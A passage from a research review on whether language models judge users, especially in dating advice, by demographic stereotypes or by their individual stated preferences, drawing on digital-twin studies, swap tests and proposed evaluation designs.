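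Neplenbroek and colleagues instead steered the model towards the group the user had stated, by adding the probe's pattern for that group to the model's internal numbers. At the end of conversations full of clashing stereotypes, the model then treated the stated group as the most likely more than 77% of the time, and for many groups it did so every time. With too much steering, the answers degraded until they contained only the group's name. The method also failed for users who had not stated a group. Steering the model towards "no information" made its indirect answers mention the stereotyped group even more often.

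Steering of this kind corrects the model's inference about who the user is, but the model may still misjudge what she wants. If it predicts that nearly all women like daily messages, making it more certain that Ruth is a woman could make its advice to her worse.

### Asking the user and inferring her reasons

The model could also ask users what they want. Neplenbroek and colleagues note that some earlier dialogue systems asked users about themselves. Asking Ruth how often she likes to hear from someone would be more useful than asking her gender. One fairly clear answer can more than halve the typical error, as in the earlier example. Asking helps less when people don't know the answer, as with the traits that will attract them to someone.

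Another approach is to infer the reason for a preference instead of the user's demographics. If Ruth dislikes daily messages because they feel like an obligation, she may also dislike a scheduled call every evening, and her gender would not have revealed that. Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) used this idea to train models in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*. Developers often tune a model on pairs of answers where people have marked one as better, so the model learns the majority's taste. The researchers had a language model describe a user who might prefer each answer, including the one most people had rejected. The descriptions covered needs, interests and personality, but avoided protected traits such as race to limit stereotyping. GPT-4o judged that 91% of the descriptions written by Llama 3.1 405B correctly explained the preference.

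The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to fit its answers to such descriptions, and compared it with a version trained on the same answers without the descriptions. Another model judged which version's answers were better and more personal. Leaving out ties, the version trained with descriptions won about 62% of the comparisons when the user's preference was uncommon and 57% when it was common. In a small test, eight students wrote 144 descriptions and rated the answers. They rated that version's answers as clearly more personal on one set of questions and slightly more so on the other.

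The user still has to describe what she wants, because the model infers reasons only while its training data is being prepared. The trained model also tended to follow whatever description it was given, even when this led to inaccurate or biased answers.

### Do models keep to what users have told them?

Even a clearly stated preference may lose its influence as a conversation goes on. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,300 preferences of 100 invented users. Each user revealed ten preferences in past conversations, some directly and others only through complaints or experiences. The researchers added unrelated conversations, then asked for something the preference should affect, such as a restaurant recommendation.

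The models followed preferences less well when users had only implied them and when the conversation history was longer. For histories of the same length, the models did worse when most of the unrelated talk came after the preference. The decline was clearest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, probably because the other models made little use of preferences to begin with. A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's past preferences helped, but in the longest histories, showing the model the five most relevant past exchanges again worked better. The models also did worse on three preferences per user that they could work out only from the reasons behind the others.

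*SEQUOR* (2026) found a similar decline for instructions taken from real conversations. Models followed even a single instruction less accurately as the conversation grew longer, and the decline was much steeper when users added several instructions over time.

Neither benchmark tests an individual's preference against a conflicting stereotype. Guo and colleagues had a model generate each user's preferences from that user's background. They tried to avoid predictable preferences but did not choose ones that contradicted expectations about the user's group. A model that failed to recall a preference and guessed from the user's group might therefore still sometimes give a suitable answer.

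Nobody appears to have tested whether a model giving dating advice follows a user's stated but unusual preference, in either short or long conversations. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) tests romantic advice, but it measures whether models uncritically agree with the user. A model could agree with everything Ruth says about her last boyfriend and still go against her stated preference by advising her next one to write every day.

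## Can a model predict what one particular person will say or choose?

The most direct evidence on whether language models can predict what an individual will say or choose comes from studies that have little to do with romance. Researchers give a model a lot of information about one real person, ask it new questions, and compare its answers with that person's. If the model still answers as similar people would, either the information was not relevant to the questions or the model failed to use it.

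The largest of these studies, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), recruited 1,784 Americans who had already spent nearly two and a half hours each answering more than 500 questions about themselves. The questions covered 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and political party, as well as personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. The researchers put all of a person's answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1 to create that person's digital twin. People and twins then answered the same questions in 19 new studies, which measured 164 preregistered outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

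The researchers used two main measures. The first is how close each twin's answer was to its owner's:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

If Ruth answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The second measure is the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, calculated separately for each question. It is high when people who answer higher than other people have twins that answer higher than other twins.

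| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people | How often it picks which of two people gave the higher answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 | 56% |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 | 55% |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 | 53% |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 | 50% |

The last column converts the correlations by assuming that answers follow bell curves. The model with no personal information had a correlation above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.

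The model was only 0.002 more accurate with hundreds of personal answers than with demographic facts, and this difference was not statistically reliable. The answers did improve the correlation, but it remained low.

### Why the two measures disagree

Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference between accuracy and correlation with two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while a model given their full data might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, so accuracy is the same, but only the second pair shows who feels less in control. On one real outcome of this kind, the full data raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, but accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91.

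A weak correlation also leaves little room for accuracy to improve. Suppose a judge knows the average answer to a question and has information about each person that correlates at r with that person's answer. If the judge uses the information as well as possible:

typical error = √(1 − r²) × typical error from always giving the average

The typical error falls by only 2% when the correlation is 0.2, and by 13% when it is 0.5. Accuracy therefore mostly reflects how well the model predicts the usual answer, so the correlation is a better measure of what a twin captures about the person it imitates.

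### Too little of the person, or too much of the group?

Peng and colleagues use "insufficient individuation" to mean that the twins stayed too close to what the model would say about anyone. The twins' answers varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin given a person's full data differed on average by 0.175 from the same model with no personal data, and by 0.252 from that person.

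"Stereotyping" here means that the twins relied too much on demographics when they departed from the model's general answer. A twin given full data differed by only 0.132 from one given demographics alone, so it resembled the demographic version more than it resembled the person it modeled.

These distances are weaker evidence than they look. All the versions came from the same model, so they would probably resemble one another more than they resembled people even if the model used personal data well. People's answers also contain noise that no twin could match. The comparison shows at most that the twins relied on group-level prediction, not that the model's beliefs about those groups were false.

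The narrow spread of the twins' answers is also hard to interpret, because a good predictor's estimates should vary less than people's actual answers. Under the weighting rule that gave an estimate of 3.0 for Ruth, a judge with weak evidence keeps every estimate near the average. If the evidence correlates at 0.2 with people's answers, the estimates should vary only 20% as much as the answers do. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reanalysed the mega-study in *Item-Mean Surrogates* and found that the twins' answers typically varied 63% as much. That is too little variation to imitate a population realistically, but more than the best guesses about individuals should have. With these figures, the typical error would be about 7% larger than if every twin had given the true average answer.

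*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites evidence from the same panel of people that twins follow their profiles too closely. The twins' answers were easier to predict from a few profile variables than those of the people they were modeled on. The twins' accuracy was 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers. Some extra predictability is unavoidable, since a twin's answers are based only on its prompt and a person's have many other causes, but more personal information should have raised accuracy.

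### How much of the person was there to find?

Ahn and colleagues measured how much a perfect twin could have predicted. They used the original panel, in which people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. They subtracted the average answer to each question and divided the remainder into three parts.

| Part of a person's difference from the average answer | Share of the variation |
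|---|---|
| A general tendency to give high or low answers | 6.4% |
| A stable reaction to the particular question | 54.8% |
| Noise, which changed between the two occasions | 38.8% |

Psychologists divide speed-dating ratings in a similar way. The average answer to a question is like a date's popularity, the general tendency is like a rater's choosiness, and the stable reaction is like a rater's special liking for one person. Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro.

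The stable reactions were the largest part, and the twins recovered only about a tenth of them, compared with about a third of the general tendency. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the stable reactions, so most of what the twins missed was real, and much of it could be predicted from that earlier answer.

Predicting the average answer for everyone was also more accurate than using the twins. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average scored 76.9 in the mega-study and the twins scored 75.8. In the original panel, the scores were 75.6 and 72.7. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the twins, because the average is available only after other people have answered the question, while a twin can answer a new one. But it shows that a twin can look accurate and still be less useful than an average that contains nothing specific to the person.

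The twins' weakness came partly from the data and partly from the model. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical program on the same personal information, plus up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict. Its correlation with people's answers stayed below 0.29, so even this large questionnaire is a weak guide to how someone will react to a new subject. On correlation, the twins matched the program trained on about 180 people, which is useful if nobody has yet run the study. On accuracy, they matched the program trained on only about 75 people.

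Ahn and colleagues made a similar comparison with ridge regression, a standard method for predicting from many variables at once. After they subtracted the average answers, the regression explained 9.0% of the remaining variation in the mega-study, and the twins explained 4.4%. In the original panel, the figures were 15.4% and 5.3%. The regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers, but its results show that the records contained more information about individuals than the twins used.

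The twins' success depended heavily on the topic. On ten questions about support for policies, they recovered stable individual reactions amounting to 13.4% of the variation around the average, compared with 0.4% on 29 other questions. People's reactions were about equally stable in both sets. Someone's party and political ideology are good predictors of which policies she supports, but a personality test may not help predict whether she would find daily messages a burden.

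### What a two-hour interview adds

Interviews have produced more encouraging results. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their life stories, relationships and views on society. They then gave a language model each full transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, and had it answer questions as that person. The questions included 177 from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour.

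The agents chose the person's exact answer 68.85% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's well-known relative accuracy of about 85%. Relative accuracy was 71% for agents given only demographic details and 70% for agents given a short self-description. Agents given the interview matched about 20 more of the person's 177 answers than agents given only demographics.

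The abstract of a revised version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* reports a smaller advantage, with relative accuracy of 83% with interviews, 82% with surveys, 86% with both and 74% with demographics alone. It suggests that the benefit of more data begins to level off once the model has enough evidence about a subject.

Always giving the average answer can score high, so a relative accuracy of 85% doesn't mean that a model has captured 85% of a person. In the original panel that Ahn and colleagues reanalysed, average answers reached 93% of people's own consistency on a similar measure, while the twins reached 89%. The demographics-only agents are therefore a better baseline than zero for Park and colleagues' interview-based agents, which clearly beat them.

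Two hours of interviews improved accuracy, while hundreds of survey answers added almost nothing in the mega-study. A likely reason is that the interviews overlapped more with the test questions. The interviewer asked about subjects such as race and policing, which the General Social Survey also covers, whereas the mega-study deliberately tested new subjects. Peng and colleagues point out that nobody can fully judge the interview result without knowing how similar the transcripts were to the test questions.

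Two further results from Park and colleagues fit this explanation. For a subset of 100 people, agents used each person's survey and game answers, leaving out any in the same category as the question they had to predict. These agents scored 76%, not much more than agents given demographics. And in economic games, where people decide how to share money or whether to trust a stranger, the interview did not reliably reduce the agents' errors. But when the researchers removed 80% of each transcript at random, relative accuracy on the survey was still 79%, so a fairly short conversation about the right subjects may be enough.

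### Why correlations within one person look higher

Park and colleagues also reported much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues, largely because the two groups calculated them differently. Park and colleagues correlated each person's answers with the agent's answers across many questions, then averaged the results over people. Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people on a single question.

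Suppose Ann and Dee each rate, from 0 to 10, how much they would enjoy three things with a partner, and a model gives both of their twins the average answers.

| | Being listened to | A quiet evening at home | Being teased in front of friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Dee | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Either woman's twin | 9 | 7 | 2 |

Ann's and Dee's twins give the same answer to each of the three questions, so their answers can't show which woman would enjoy a particular behaviour more. Those answers still correlate at 0.92 with Ann's own and at 0.88 with Dee's, but only because they reflect that nearly everyone would rather have a partner listen to them than tease them in front of friends.

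Studies that calculated both figures on the same data found the expected gap. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several models on the panel used for the mega-study. Correlations across questions were medium to large, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30 and no better than chance on about half of the tasks.

In experiments, too, a model can reproduce the average effect without predicting which people will answer differently from the rest. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) compared people with their digital twins in 12 experiments, each with two conditions. In one experiment, changing the wording of a choice shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between a person's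 answer and their twin's was only 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028.

### People with unusual traits

Low average error can also hide large errors about people who differ from the norm. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had four older models read the Facebook posts of 125 people and fill in a 60-question personality test as each person would. The researchers compared the models' scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the people's own scores on a personality test. They also had the models take the test without any posts.

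For openness to experience, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 points when it was given people's posts and answered one question at a time. Drawing scores at random from a large population gave an error of 0.68, but Gemma and Llama reached 0.47 without any posts. GPT-4's advantage over random scores therefore doesn't show that it learned anything from the posts. The people in the sample were unusually open, with a median score of 4.25, so a model could do well by rating everyone as fairly open.

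When the researchers grouped people by their true scores, GPT-4's errors were very uneven.

| People's true openness | GPT-4's average error |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | about 1.1 |
| Middle half | about 0.4 |
| Highest quarter | about 0.2 |

Across traits, the models did best on people near the middle and often gave answers too close to the average for everyone else. Even the ideal weighting rule pulls estimates towards the average, so larger errors for unusual people don't by themselves show that a model failed. Comparing the models' answers with and without the posts is more informative. Reading the posts sometimes helped a great deal, cutting Llama's error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68 when it answered the whole test at once. In other cases the posts made no difference or made the predictions worse, and longer texts did not consistently reduce the errors.

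When the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's true personality scores instead of their Facebook posts, its answers followed the scores fairly consistently, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism. This suggests that GPT-4 could express an unusual personality and mainly had difficulty inferring one from the posts. However, the sample was small, the models were old, and Facebook posts may reveal little about some traits.

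Peng and colleagues found a related pattern in GPT-4.1. Its twins were more accurate for people with moderate political views and religious habits, and for people with more education and income. A dating service that tested its twins mainly on such users could overestimate the twins' accuracy for everyone else.

### Better twins and newer models

Choosing relevant personal information seems to help a model more than adding more information. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a method that learns which of a person's past answers matter for each kind of question. With GPT-5.4 nano, a small 2026 model, the method raised the share of exactly correct answers from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of the survey and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another. Some of this gain could come from better guesses about common answers, since this measure does not distinguish between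 predicting the individual and predicting the average person.

Zhang and Ma's results also suggest that the relevance of personal information matters more than the amount. When models predicted people's answers to a personality test, a selection of closely related information worked nearly as well as all the information the researchers had, and sometimes better. Jia and Sharma (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, similarly found the clearest gains when a system retrieved relevant past answers from a long-running survey panel. But their personas still did worst on subjective questions and rare answers, where an unusual preference would appear.

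Newer models have not reliably solved the problem. In the mega-study, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve on the best GPT-4.1 version, whose correlation across people was 0.232. Wang and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B, on how American partisans view each other. Newer models and richer profiles improved some results, but not consistently enough for twins to replace human respondents. In Zhang and Ma's tests, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 known effects, compared with 5 to 7 for the other models, which is an advance in predicting how people behave on average. These studies did not include the most capable models of late 2026, which might do better with the same records.

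Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task, has made some twins differ more from one another without making them more like their owners. After Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. Yet Ahn and colleagues calculated that the part of people's question-specific reactions that the twins could predict fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variation around the average.

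Fine-tuning can appear to work on the training data yet fail on new studies. Developers trained another model on 170 social science studies and set aside 40 others. One version explained 7.6% of the variation around the average in the studies it was trained on, but only 0.7% in the new ones, where an untuned GPT-4o mini explained 1.8%. The training probably taught the model about particular questions rather than how to understand a new person.

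### Sending a twin on a date

Peng and colleagues list dating on someone's behalf among the uses developers hope for. Besides answering questions, such an agent has to meet a stranger and decide whether its owner would like them. In Ye and colleagues' simulated conversations, the twins could barely identify which of two people had liked the other more.

Making a twin sound more like its owner did not help it predict real liking. When Ye and colleagues trained their twins on people's speech and adjusted the model's internal activity to fit each person, the correlation with real liking fell from 0.28 to 0.09 in an exploratory test. The altered twins often repeated whole sentences, which real speakers in these calls never did. An earlier, planned test also showed no benefit.

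Training a statistical model to interpret the twin's impressions was more promising. After a call, each twin answered seven questions, such as whether it had enjoyed the conversation and would talk again. The model, trained on 574 other real calls, combined these answers with the owner's questionnaire and past ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.26 with people's own ratings, compared with 0.20 without the twin's answers, though the margin of error just included no improvement. About 61% of the time, the model correctly picked which person had liked the other more, but it did equally well without the twin's answers because its accuracy came from data on how generously each person tends to rate.

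A dating agent could still seem to work well. Comparing several candidates for one owner is like comparing one person's answers to several questions, so the agent could often be right just by choosing whoever is popular, as on the speed dates. But it would miss a candidate whom only its owner would have liked.

The evidence on twins also weakens the case for simulating a relationship before two people meet. The guarantee that Shang and colleagues proved requires agents to imitate each person closely, and twins given hundreds of their owners' answers still do not do this on new questions. Peng and colleagues found that twins were worse at telling people apart when one answer was more socially acceptable, and were more likely than their owners to answer that people can be trusted. If these tendencies carry over to dating, an agent might describe its owner as more patient than she is, or treat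 a stranger as trustworthy when she would not.

An agent is probably best used to apply wishes its owner has already stated. If Ruth has told it that she wants children and dislikes daily messages, it can look for someone who agrees, and it should ask her about anything important she has not mentioned. It has much less basis for rejecting a man because her twin's simulated conversation with him went badly. Ye and colleagues recommend that people treat a twin's verdict as a hint and confirm it by meeting. That works for the introductions an agent proposes, but Ruth would never learn about a good match it had turned down for her.

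## How can a test separate stereotyping from missed individual preference?

Overall accuracy can't separate the two failures, because models that have learned different things can reach the same score. For example, two models might predict the ratings that Ann and Dee gave Bo and Cy. One has learned only that Bo is more popular, so it always predicts 7 for Bo and 5 for Cy. The other has learned that Ann especially likes Bo and Dee especially likes Cy, but nothing about popularity.

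| | Real rating | Model that knows only popularity | Model that knows only special liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's rating of Bo | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Ann's rating of Cy | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Dee's rating of Bo | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Dee's rating of Cy | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Correlation with the ratings | | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Correlation with the relationship effects | | 0 | 1 |

Both models are off by one point on every prediction, so the average error doesn't distinguish them either. Yet the first model has learned nothing about Ann or Dee and would make the same predictions for any other woman. Its score also doesn't show whether it predicts 7 for Bo because it has learned how people react to him or because it generalizes about men of his height or profession. Researchers need further tests to determine the reason for a prediction.

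### Changing who the person seems to be

A swap test shows whether a model relies on a person's identity. Researchers have repeatedly run this test on romantic judgments, including Sancheti and colleagues with film dialogue and others with couples' quarrels. A changed answer doesn't show that the model's underlying belief is false, since women and men may really differ on the question. Passing the test also doesn't show that a model accounts for individual preferences. The model that uses only popularity would pass, because it predicts the same ratings for every rater.

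A model's answer should sometimes change with the speaker's identity. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) describes tests of models that process speech. Some requests explicitly called for an answer suited to the speaker's age or gender, while in others these details were irrelevant. When told the speaker's group outright, the models adapted better to the first kind of request but also stereotyped more on the second. A swap test that used only requests where identity is irrelevant would give the best score to a model that always ignores it.

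The result also depends on how researchers signal the group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* covers 14.8 million prompts in which users asked for medical, salary or legal advice, such as whether an employer was breaking the law by not paying overtime. The right answers did not depend on race or gender. The researchers signalled the user's race (Black or white) and gender (man or woman) through a first name, an explicit label or an earlier conversation. For race, they also rewrote the prompts in African American English. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 answered yes or no, or named a salary.

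The signals led to conflicting conclusions about the same groups. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals of race pointed in opposite directions by more than chance would explain. Signals of gender conflicted just as often. A researcher who used only one signal would have contradicted the majority of signals in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority is not necessarily right, so these figures measure disagreement rather than error. The answers depended more on how the researchers signalled a group than on which group it was. Changes in the answers correlated at about 0.98 between Black and white users with the same kind of signal, but at about 0.66 between different signals of the same race.

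Models often miss a signal of the user's identity. When asked to guess the user's race, Llama and GPT-5.2 identified more than 99% of Black users from a label, but fewer than 15% from dialect and fewer than 2% from an earlier conversation. A signal can also change a model's answers even if the model doesn't infer the user's race from it. OLMo never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect affected its answers more than those of the other models, perhaps because the rewritten prompts used simpler sentences. Sancheti and colleagues used only names, so their results for Asian couples might differ if the dialogue or a label had indicated the speakers' ethnicity. The advice study recommends using several realistic signals and reporting the result for each.

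Another drawback of explicit labels is that a model may respond to them with whatever answer sounds fair. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* with factorial surveys, which present short descriptions of people and vary several details at once so that researchers can calculate the effect of each. This format also partly hides the study's purpose, so people are less likely to give merely respectable answers. In four surveys of about 500 people each, respondents judged how close they could imagine being to an immigrant, whether they would hire an applicant, whether a wage was fair and whether they would invite someone to view a property. Eleven models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families judged the same descriptions.

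The tuned models often favoured groups that people rated lower. On the five-point scale for property viewings, people rated trans women 0.21 points below men who were not trans, and gay applicants 0.11 points below straight ones. The untuned Llama 3.1 70B gave similar penalties of 0.18 and 0.12. The tuned version rated trans women 0.05 points higher than men who were not trans and rated gay and straight applicants alike.

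On other tests, the same models showed stereotypes. They tended to pick the stereotyped answer when a question did not contain enough information, and they wrote more toxic continuations for sentences about African Americans than for sentences about European Americans. Weeber and colleagues therefore suspect that words such as "trans" trigger socially desirable answers that models learned in tuning. Their evidence only partly supports this, because the untuned Mistral model also favoured trans women, by 0.17 points. And on the questions with too little information, the tuned Llama 70B had a stereotype score of 32.1 for age but only 1.4 for gender identity, where 0 means no preference. It may therefore have rated trans applicants favourably without having an underlying stereotype about them.

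A model could pass a swap test that describes two men as "a gay couple" but still fail to recognise two men in love from their conversation. A test of romantic judgment should include both labelled couples and couples whose relationship the model must infer from what they say.

### Comparing with demographics alone

Researchers can test whether a model uses personal information by comparing the predictions it makes with that information to those it makes from demographic facts alone, as Malone and colleagues did for opinions. If adding Ruth's own words to her age and gender makes the predictions no more accurate, the model has either ignored her words or found nothing useful in them. Nobody appears to have run this comparison on a language model's judgments of attraction.

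A test should also include a version with no information about the person, to measure how much that information adds. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, had seven models answer 55 questions about values as each of 1,000 real survey respondents would. GPT-5.1's answers had an average correlation of 0.61 with a person's own when the model was given the person's demographics, and 0.58 when it was given nothing about the person. Demographic profiles raised the correlation for five of the seven models, by 0.03 to 0.27, and lowered it for the other two.

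Zhong and colleagues also measured how often a model's answers for a person were closer to the typical answers of that person's group than the person's own answers were. A randomly chosen member of the same group would be closer about 50% of the time, while GPT-5.1 was closer 81% of the time and Qwen2.5 72B 83%. They then shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to estimate the rate expected by chance, and five of the seven models exceeded it for all six demographic attributes tested. The researchers conclude that the models' gains in accuracy came with a loss of individuality.

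That conclusion is too strong, because the profiles contained only demographic facts. With no other information about a person, a judge can do little better than give the group's typical answer, and always doing so would produce a rate of nearly 100%. The high rates show that the models made group-level predictions, but not that they overlooked information about the individual. When the researchers replaced the profiles with simulated conversations, the rates fell to between 20% and 72%, but the less typical answers were not necessarily more faithful to the person. Another model had written the conversations from the same demographic profiles, so they contained no real evidence about the individual's values, and for most models the correlations fell slightly.

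Researchers also need to check whether the model's generalisations about the group are true. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), simulated people answered questions from a real opinion survey. Where the survey showed one demographic group favouring a position more than another, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and in the opposite direction in 51. For romance, researchers could prompt a model to estimate how much women and men of various ages want daily contact, then compare its estimates with survey averages. This would detect a false stereotype even if the model stops applying it once a person states her own preference.

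In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), people looked at four pictures and wrote down the objects, ideas and feeling that each one brought to mind. GPT-4o mini received a person's answers for three pictures and predicted the answers for the fourth. The researchers compared these predictions with the person's real answers, with predictions based only on group identity, and with other participants' answers. A romantic version could give a model Ann's reactions to dates with three men and have it predict her reaction to a fourth. If another woman's reaction to the fourth man predicted Ann's as well as the model did, the test would give no evidence that the model had captured Ann's individual preferences.

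### Predicting who especially likes whom

The most direct test of whether a model can judge a particular pair is to have it predict relationship effects. For every date at an event, the model would separately predict how much the man liked the woman and how much she liked him. Researchers would then apply the social relations model to both the predictions and the real ratings, and correlate what remains after removing choosiness and popularity. The model in the first table that uses only popularity would score 0.

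Joel and colleagues ran this test on speed dates with random forests, and the forests failed it. No published study appears to have run it with a language model. Matz and colleagues had GPT-4 give a single rating per date, and Shang and colleagues predicted whether a couple would match, so neither study can separate special liking from popularity. Ye and colleagues came closest by testing whether a model could predict which of two strangers had liked the other more, but a model can do that by identifying who rates people generously. The 2007 speed dates would suit the full test, because researchers would only need to request two ratings per transcript instead of one.

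A model could score high without knowing anything about the individuals, because some relationship effects follow from group patterns, such as engineers liking other engineers. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with demographics alone and count only the improvement over that score as knowledge of the individuals. A low score is harder to interpret, because the transcript may not show why Ann liked someone. Comparing the model with people who read the same transcripts would be fairer than comparing it with a perfect score.

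That standard requires enough readers. In the study by Matz and colleagues, the four readers' ratings had an average reliability of only 0.46. If that figure is the reliability of the four ratings averaged together, about nineteen readers would be needed to reach 0.80. With four, a model could seem to match human judgment mainly because the human ratings were inconsistent.

### Stating an unusual preference

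None of these tests shows how a model responds when someone clearly states a wish that is unusual for her group. Researchers can test this by comparing the model's predictions before and after it reads the statement. In the table, three models predict how much a woman wants daily contact, on a scale from 0 to 10. As in Ruth's case, the true average for women is 7, and the right weight on a clear statement is 0.8. The second model gives the statement a weight of only 0.2. The third uses the right weight but overestimates the average for women as 9.

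| What the woman has said | Accurate model | Model that overlooks the individual | Model with a false stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| "I like hearing from someone most days" (points to 7) | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| "Daily messages feel like homework" (points to 2) | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |

The first row exposes the false stereotype, and the last row exposes the model that overlooks the individual. The typical statement in the middle does little to reveal either fault, so a test set made up mostly of typical people will miss both. The change between the first and last rows gives the weight that each model put on the statement:

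weight = (prediction with the statement − prediction without it) / (value the statement points to − prediction without it)

This calculation separates the two failures. The weight is (6 − 7) / (2 − 7) = 0.2 for the model that overlooks the individual and (3.4 − 9) / (2 − 9) = 0.8 for the model with the false stereotype. The second weight is correct even though that model's starting point is wrong.

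A full experiment could begin by asking several hundred people about 60 questions on what they want from a partner, such as how often they like to talk, whether they enjoy surprises and who should pay. They would answer each question with a number and explain it in a sentence or two. The numbers would give the true group averages. The researchers would then pair explanations from people near their group's average with explanations from people far from it, matching them for length and clarity. Readers who did not know the writers' groups would judge what number each explanation suggests.

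The model would make each prediction in a separate conversation, because the order of questions can affect its answers. Vitali and Banaji found a stronger order effect in both of their models than in 294 people from an earlier experiment. The researchers would also present the same statement as coming from a woman and from a man. If women's average is 7 and men's is 3, a statement pointing to 2 is unusual for a woman and ordinary for a man. Any difference in the weight would then come from the group label, not the wording.

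Some questions should require an inference beyond the person's statement. A model that reads "daily messages feel like homework" and predicts that the writer dislikes daily messages has only understood the sentence. A harder question is whether she would welcome a phone call every evening, and the researchers would already have her answer. They could also use such answers to find how much weight a model should give a statement to best predict what people want, instead of assuming that it should follow every statement completely.

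A second group of people would get the same information as the model and attempt the same predictions. *How and When Do Individuating Information and Social Category Information Influence Implicit Judgments...* (Rubinstein and Jussim, 2025) cites a large analysis of earlier experiments on how people judge others. Highly relevant personal information had an average effect of r = 0.71, while group membership had an effect of 0.25 even when people knew nothing else. A model that barely changed its prediction after a clear statement of preference would therefore differ from people as well as from the ideal rule. People make a better standard when they can concentrate. *Integrating stereotypes and individuating information based on informativeness under cognitive load* (Vrantsidis and Cunningham) reports that people come close to the ideal weighting in simple situations, but that other demands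 on their attention can change how they combine the information.

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on romantic preferences, although related work covers parts of it. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) had twelve models draw conclusions about 150 invented users, divided equally into people who fit stereotypes, people who defy them and neutral cases. Another model judged which conclusions were unsupported. The rate of unsupported conclusions was 44.8% for users who fit stereotypes and 37.0% for users who defied them, and all twelve models showed a gap in this direction. Unusual details may therefore discourage some stereotyping. But the study did not test whether models followed a preference that a user had stated.

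*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) studied real survey respondents whose opinions were unusual for people with their background. One example is a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because she worries about the electricity grid. A model has overlooked her individual view only if she mentioned the grid and it still predicted that she would support the phase-out. If it knew only about her activism, it was right to predict the usual answer for an activist, even though she disagrees.

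Their results also show how accuracy can mislead. Before further training, all three of their small models answered exactly 13.8% of the political questions correctly, which suggests that they gave the same answers to everyone. With the researchers' method, Llama 3.1 8B reached 48.4%. Chu and colleagues attribute such gains to a better grasp of unusual people, but much of this gain could have come from switching to a more common answer. Reporting the results separately for typical and unusual answers would help settle this.

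### Test format, sample size and graders

A model may follow a preference in a questionnaire but abandon it in conversation. In *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), models played users with assigned traits. The typical model kept to its food preferences 81.2% of the time in survey questions but only 49.3% in chats, where other people's suggestions could sway it. For sports, the figures were 66.7% and 34.4%. Models also followed each trait less faithfully when they had to keep to several at once. An experiment on romantic preferences should therefore include ordinary conversations about dating as well as rating scales, and should mention the unusual preference among other details.

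Many studies of romantic and social judgment use only a few scenarios, written by the researchers. Mahmud and colleagues invented 12 students, with only two men and two women at each level of attractiveness. Testing more models makes the result more certain for those 12 profiles, but not for other people. Suppose the weight a model gives to personal statements varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 12 scenarios, the margin of error for its average weight is almost 0.2, even if each question is asked a thousand times. With 100 scenarios, it is about 0.06.

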